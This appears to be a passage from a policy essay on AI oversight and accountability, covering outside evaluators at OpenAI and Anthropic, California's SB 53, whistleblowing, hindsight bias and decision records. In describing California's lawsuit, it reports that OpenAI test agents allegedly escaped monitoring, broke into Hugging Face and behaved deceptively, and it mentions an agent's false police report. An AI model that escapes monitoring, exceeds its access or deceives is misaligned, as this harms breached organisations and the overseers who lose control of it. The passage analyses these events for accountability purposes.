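Suppose an engineer outside the approved group knows that colleagues switched off a monitor for a weekend. To discuss it with Apollo, the engineer would first have to tell OpenAI about the conversation. Apollo could then publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo could not establish it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, but the public would not learn about the monitor.

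Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for the other organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that are only in internal use. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training and publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.

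| Reviewer | What it sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Its findings, after narrow redactions that it may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training records; approved staff | Two reports, after redactions whose effects it may explain |
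| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one training run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Its findings, except on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | Some of its findings |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, said the company wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

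Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. No assessor is responsible for deciding, for example, whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers procedure but not the quality of the decisions. A company would need both kinds of review to find out whether it followed its rules and whether doing so led to a sound result.

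### Decisions that nobody appeals

Most appeals come from people who know that a decision has hurt them. Van Rootselaar could have appealed the ban on her first ChatGPT account, but the people she later killed had no way to appeal the decision not to call the police, because they didn't know about it.

Under the Digital Services Act, someone who reports an illegal post on a public platform can complain if the platform leaves it up, and can also take the dispute to an outside body. The Oversight Board also hears cases about posts that Meta refused to remove. These appeals work because other people can see the post, whereas usually only the user and the company can see a threat made in a private conversation with a chatbot.

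In the earlier example of 108 flagged conversations, the mediocre reviewer acted against about 26 users, 20 of whom were harmless, and dismissed the flags on about 82 others, one or two of whom were dangerous. All 20 harmless users could appeal, but the dangerous users whose flags were dismissed had no reason to, so an appeals body would miss those errors.

Appeals could make the reviewer worse at catching threats. If managers judge reviewers by how many of their decisions are reversed on appeal, a reviewer can get a perfect record by dismissing every file. The company would need a separate check on dismissals to discourage this. An outsider could read all 82 dismissals in about 27 hours, at 20 minutes each. A random sample of ten would take a little over three hours but would have only about a one in five chance of including a dangerous user.

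The company could protect harmless users' privacy by removing names and limiting the check to cases its staff disagreed about. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a rule letting any two dissenting employees send the file to an independent expert would have allowed an appeal without public disclosure.

Employees are also best placed to challenge a model's rating. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, partly so they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Those objections can lead to an outside review when the model is highly capable or when the Trust requests one.

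### Should outside reviewers be able to say no?

Of these outside reviews, only the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind the company. There is a reasonable case for leaving it that way.

Outside specialists usually know part of the problem very well. METR may be better than a company at judging whether a model can automate research, but the decision to release a model also depends on its security, its benefits and what will happen to customers who rely on it. An assessor with six weeks' access to one set of tests would be a poor judge of all that. OpenAI values outside testers partly as protection against "self-confirmation", which they can provide without a vote on the release.

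Binding review could also be slow. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval in August, it might have waited 83 days, although METR would probably have worked faster if a release had depended on its answer. Such a delay could hold up a security fix as well as a dangerous model.

Perhaps the strongest argument for leaving the final decision with the chief executive is that they can't blame anyone else for it. If a reviewer has to approve each release, the company can point to the approval when something goes wrong, and it has a new reason to pick reviewers who are easy to satisfy. The company may also disclose less to a reviewer that can stop its products than to one that can only criticise them.

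One objection to relying on published criticism is that it works only if somebody acts on it. The chief executive may ignore a critical report, and customers may never read it. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold nearly four months after the date its assessment of the models covered. A published disagreement may come too late to change the decision it concerns, though it can improve the next one.

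Giving a reviewer a veto also does not have to relieve the company of responsibility. A drug company remains responsible for its product after a regulator approves it, and an AI company could remain responsible for a model that a reviewer had cleared. Vetoes can cause delay, but *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI already accepts delay from its nonprofit's safety committee.

An outside reviewer can have useful powers that are stronger than criticism but weaker than a veto. For example, a company could let a reviewer postpone a release for 30 days, during which the chief executive would have to answer the objection in writing and send the objection and the answer to the board. The company would keep the final decision because the reviewer couldn't block the model permanently, but the directors would read the objection while they could still stop the release.

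## Who answers for a wrong decision

The argument for leaving the final decision with a company depends on somebody there answering for it if it is wrong. In practice, the blame may fall on the wrong person or on nobody.

### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and of the company that built it.

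One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over at a very difficult moment, but many accounts blamed them for the crash.

A reviewer of flagged users can be blamed for a mistake that software helped cause. Suppose software summarizes a user's conversations but leaves out the message about buying a rifle. The reviewer, who has 20 minutes for the file, trusts the summary and dismisses the case. The user then shoots someone. The company can truthfully say that a trained person made the final decision, which makes it seem fair to blame that person.

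Something similar could have happened after the break-in at Hugging Face. People could easily blame OpenAI's on-call staff for letting the test run continue after the June alert, even though the staff may not have known what another team had seen in May.

Blame depends on whether a careful person could have decided correctly with the information, time and authority that the company provided. A reviewer who had the whole file and plenty of time but didn't bother to read it deserves the blame, and being close to the machine is not in itself an excuse.

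### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Suppose a company releases a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital's computers. The testers had warned, deep in a long report, that they had only three days to test it. A manager left the warning out of the summary. The advisory group read the summary and recommended release, the chief executive followed the recommendation, and the directors heard a short briefing and didn't object. The company released a model it had barely tested, though nobody in this chain had decided to do that.

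Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. The first overlooks the advisers who shaped the decision, and the second treats the testers who gave the warning the same as the manager who removed it. Thompson would ask whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Ignorance is a poor excuse when a person could easily have found out. The manager knew the tests had lasted three days. The chief executive didn't, but could have asked. Both may be seriously at fault, since one person's blame doesn't reduce another's.

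This method requires knowing who did what. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting don't know for certain who turned down the referral to the police, so they can't yet apply it.

### When the decider also interprets the rules

Even if everyone knows who decided, it may be impossible to show that the decision broke a rule. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Unlike a football referee, who can wrongly award a goal, this scorer can't make a mistake, because there is no scoring rule to misapply.

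Suppose a safety framework forbids releasing a dangerous model until the safeguards are "sufficient", and the chief executive decides what is sufficient. Every release then complies with the framework, because releasing the model amounts to ruling that the safeguards are sufficient. This is true even if the chief executive is sincere each time. The rule can restrain the chief executive only if something else, such as an earlier published explanation or a court, partly determines what it means.

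### A company's own rules as law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Large developers are companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty in court.

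The maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for these duties, so it is unlikely on its own to deter a company from an important release. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might still hurt it with customers and in other lawsuits.

The duty covers an arbiter's decisions only when they concern catastrophic risks, and a violent user usually threatens far fewer people than the law's definition requires. A company's criteria for reporting such a user to the police would therefore normally fall outside its framework, and the company could ignore them without breaking this part of the law.

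A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This seems to let a company follow a new rule for up to a month while the public still has the old one. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor. A company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

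The state may not find out about a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on news reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law more favorably, as a way to let companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. But it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

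### Whose reading should count

SB 53 doesn't specify whose interpretation prevails when a framework is unclear. This kind of question arose when OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Suppose a company writes in its framework that "outside experts will test every major model before release". It then releases an updated model that contractors it pays have tested. The company says that contractors are outside experts and that, in any case, the update wasn't major. A hospital that bought the model had understood the sentence to promise independent testing of anything new.

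The company knows best what it meant, and its technical terms may have special meanings that outsiders miss. But if its own reading always prevailed, the legal duty would require only what the company said it required.

Relying on the plain words lets anyone check whether the company complied. Those words may settle whether a paid contractor is "outside", but "major" is too vague to settle whether the update counts.

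The hospital's understanding deserves some weight because companies publish frameworks partly so that people will trust them. Similarly, the test for a misleading statement under California's consumer law is whether it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public. However, readers rely on different things, and most customers have probably never opened a safety framework.

A court could combine these approaches. It could first read the words as an informed outsider would. If that didn't settle the matter, it could accept the company's interpretation, provided the company had published it before making the decision. If the company hadn't, the court could ask what a reasonable reader would have relied on. This would reward companies for explaining their interpretations early. The Midas Project made a similar point about GPT-5.3-Codex when it argued that OpenAI should have clarified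 any unclear rules before the release.

The main objection is that companies might respond by writing vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires companies to describe their approach to thresholds and safeguards but not to be precise. Officials could help by explaining in advance how they will interpret common terms. Lawfare recommended this for California's AI statutes, partly to encourage companies to comply in good faith.

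Under the law, a false statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI might therefore have a defence if it said it had complied when it hadn't. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework, though a judge could consider good faith when deciding how serious the violation was.

California has not announced a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state did take OpenAI to court over the safety of its models, but that case concerned the break-in at Hugging Face.

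### California's suit against OpenAI

On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes. California opened a formal investigation that month, served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November.

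The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

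The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively but deliberately removed safeguards during testing, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company was at the same time assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control.

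The state is suing OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, along with up to 100 unnamed parties it may identify later. Suing the organisation avoids scapegoating the staff who answered an alert, but a ruling against OpenAI might not establish which of its leaders accepted the risk.

The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. This helps the state because a judge can decide whether OpenAI endangered or misled the public without first ruling on whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident". SB 53 also doesn't remove companies' duties under other laws, so complying with it wouldn't protect OpenAI from these claims. But the complaint does allege that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

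California is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 times OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of agents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. Counting each person OpenAI allegedly misled could make the total much larger.

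According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. His first point has some support in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), which cites testimony to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This practice could still be careless even if it is common.

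The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. No court had ruled on any of the claims when the suit was filed.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents besides the break-in, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

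The reporting law, SB 53, may also change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants it to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. A company that failed to monitor its agents could then break the law even if its own framework did not cover monitoring.

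### Staff who report a breach

The Los Angeles Times reported that California's attorney general asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Often only employees know that a company ignored a warning, and they have the most to lose by saying so.

Any employee in California who reasonably believes that a company has broken SB 53 can report it to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. This includes breaches of the company's own framework. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's major success is that employees can now report many more safety problems.

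A smaller group can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

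The law generally doesn't protect contractors and outside evaluators, though companies often hire them to test dangerous models. It also doesn't list journalists among the people covered employees can safely disclose information to.

Staff have the weakest legal protection when they disagree about a flagged user. Suppose a reviewer believes that a user will kill several people, but a manager refuses to tell the police. The danger is far below SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the refusal probably doesn't violate any part of that law. A reviewer who called the police anyway might have little legal protection from being fired.

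Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and tell its officers and directors about the concerns at least every quarter, except for any the complaint accuses. This could help with the problem of many hands, because directors who received the warning can't later claim they were unaware of it.

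An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their lawyers. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a large AI company.

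Company policies can cover more people and more kinds of concern. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation and promises to investigate. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. But a company can rewrite its policy or interpret it narrowly. In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after news reports that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

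### Knowing how it ended

Someone who reports a bad decision before any harm has occurred can only argue that it is too risky, but after a disaster the same decision looks obviously wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. He had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

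Hindsight bias affects judgments of blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of participants thought that a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among other participants, who were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, more than half judged the city negligent. Warning people about the bias made no significant difference.

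Susan and Gary LaBine studied a decision much like a referral. In their 1996 experiment, people judged how a therapist had handled a potentially dangerous patient. They were more likely to call the therapist negligent if they read that the patient had later become violent, even though the therapist had acted the same way in each case.

An outcome can still be evidence about the risk. If a company believes that one in 10,000 users like this will attack someone, and two of the first 50 do, it has almost certainly underestimated the danger. A single attack is much weaker evidence.

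California's claim that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" also came after the event. A court can guard against hindsight bias by focusing on what OpenAI knew beforehand, such as the agents' unauthorised internet access in May and the alert in June. It would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Staff would have had less reason to treat the June alert as special if they had investigated hundreds of false alarms, and more reason if OpenAI had already lost control of other agents many times.

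### A record made at the time

Reviewers should judge a past decision by whether it was reasonable given what the decision-makers knew, or should have found out, at the time. The decision-makers' own memory of this is unreliable because hindsight bias affects them too, so they need a record made before they knew the result.

The table gives an invented record for the user who wrote in early December that a former boss would "be sorry by Christmas".

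| Entry | Example | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Violence score of 0.91; 3 December, 09:12 | Whether the software raised the case in time |
| Evidence seen | 40 of 212 messages; no search for other accounts | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance of deciding correctly |
| Criterion and its reading | "Credible and imminent"; "imminent" taken to mean within a week | Whether the company changed the meaning afterwards |
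| Dissent | A colleague thought the threat credible and wanted to call the police | Whether the warning reached the decider |
| Decider | The duty manager, by name | Who has to explain the decision |
| Reasons | No weapon or date; user has posted similar fiction | Whether the reasons fit the evidence |

In this example, the reviewer saw less than a fifth of the messages. If the user had mentioned a gun in a message the reviewer didn't see, an investigator should ask who decided to show the reviewer so few. Because the criterion is recorded, the company could not later claim that "imminent" had always meant within a month. If the record said only that "the safety team" had decided, each member could say that someone else made the choice.

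The company should timestamp each entry and keep the original when anyone corrects it. It could then test a disputed decision by giving experienced reviewers the record, mixed in with records of cases that ended harmlessly, without telling them any of the outcomes. If seven out of ten reviewers would have made the same decision, it would be hard to call the person who made it careless, though the company might still need a better criterion.

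At three minutes each, writing records for the 108 files in the earlier example would take about five and a half hours a day, on top of 36 hours of reading. A company could use a shorter form for obvious false alarms. It would also have to protect the records, because they contain people's private conversations. Busy reviewers may start pasting the same reasons into every record, so somebody should occasionally compare the reasons with the messages.

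The biggest obstacle to keeping decision records is probably legal risk. A note that a colleague wanted to call the police would be especially useful to a victim's lawyer, so a company's own lawyers may prefer that nobody writes it down. If keeping records is voluntary, companies that keep honest ones could look worse in court than companies that keep none. SB 53 already requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of documents they publish under it. Legislators could also require decision records, and let courts assume that a company without one ignored the objections its staff say they raised.
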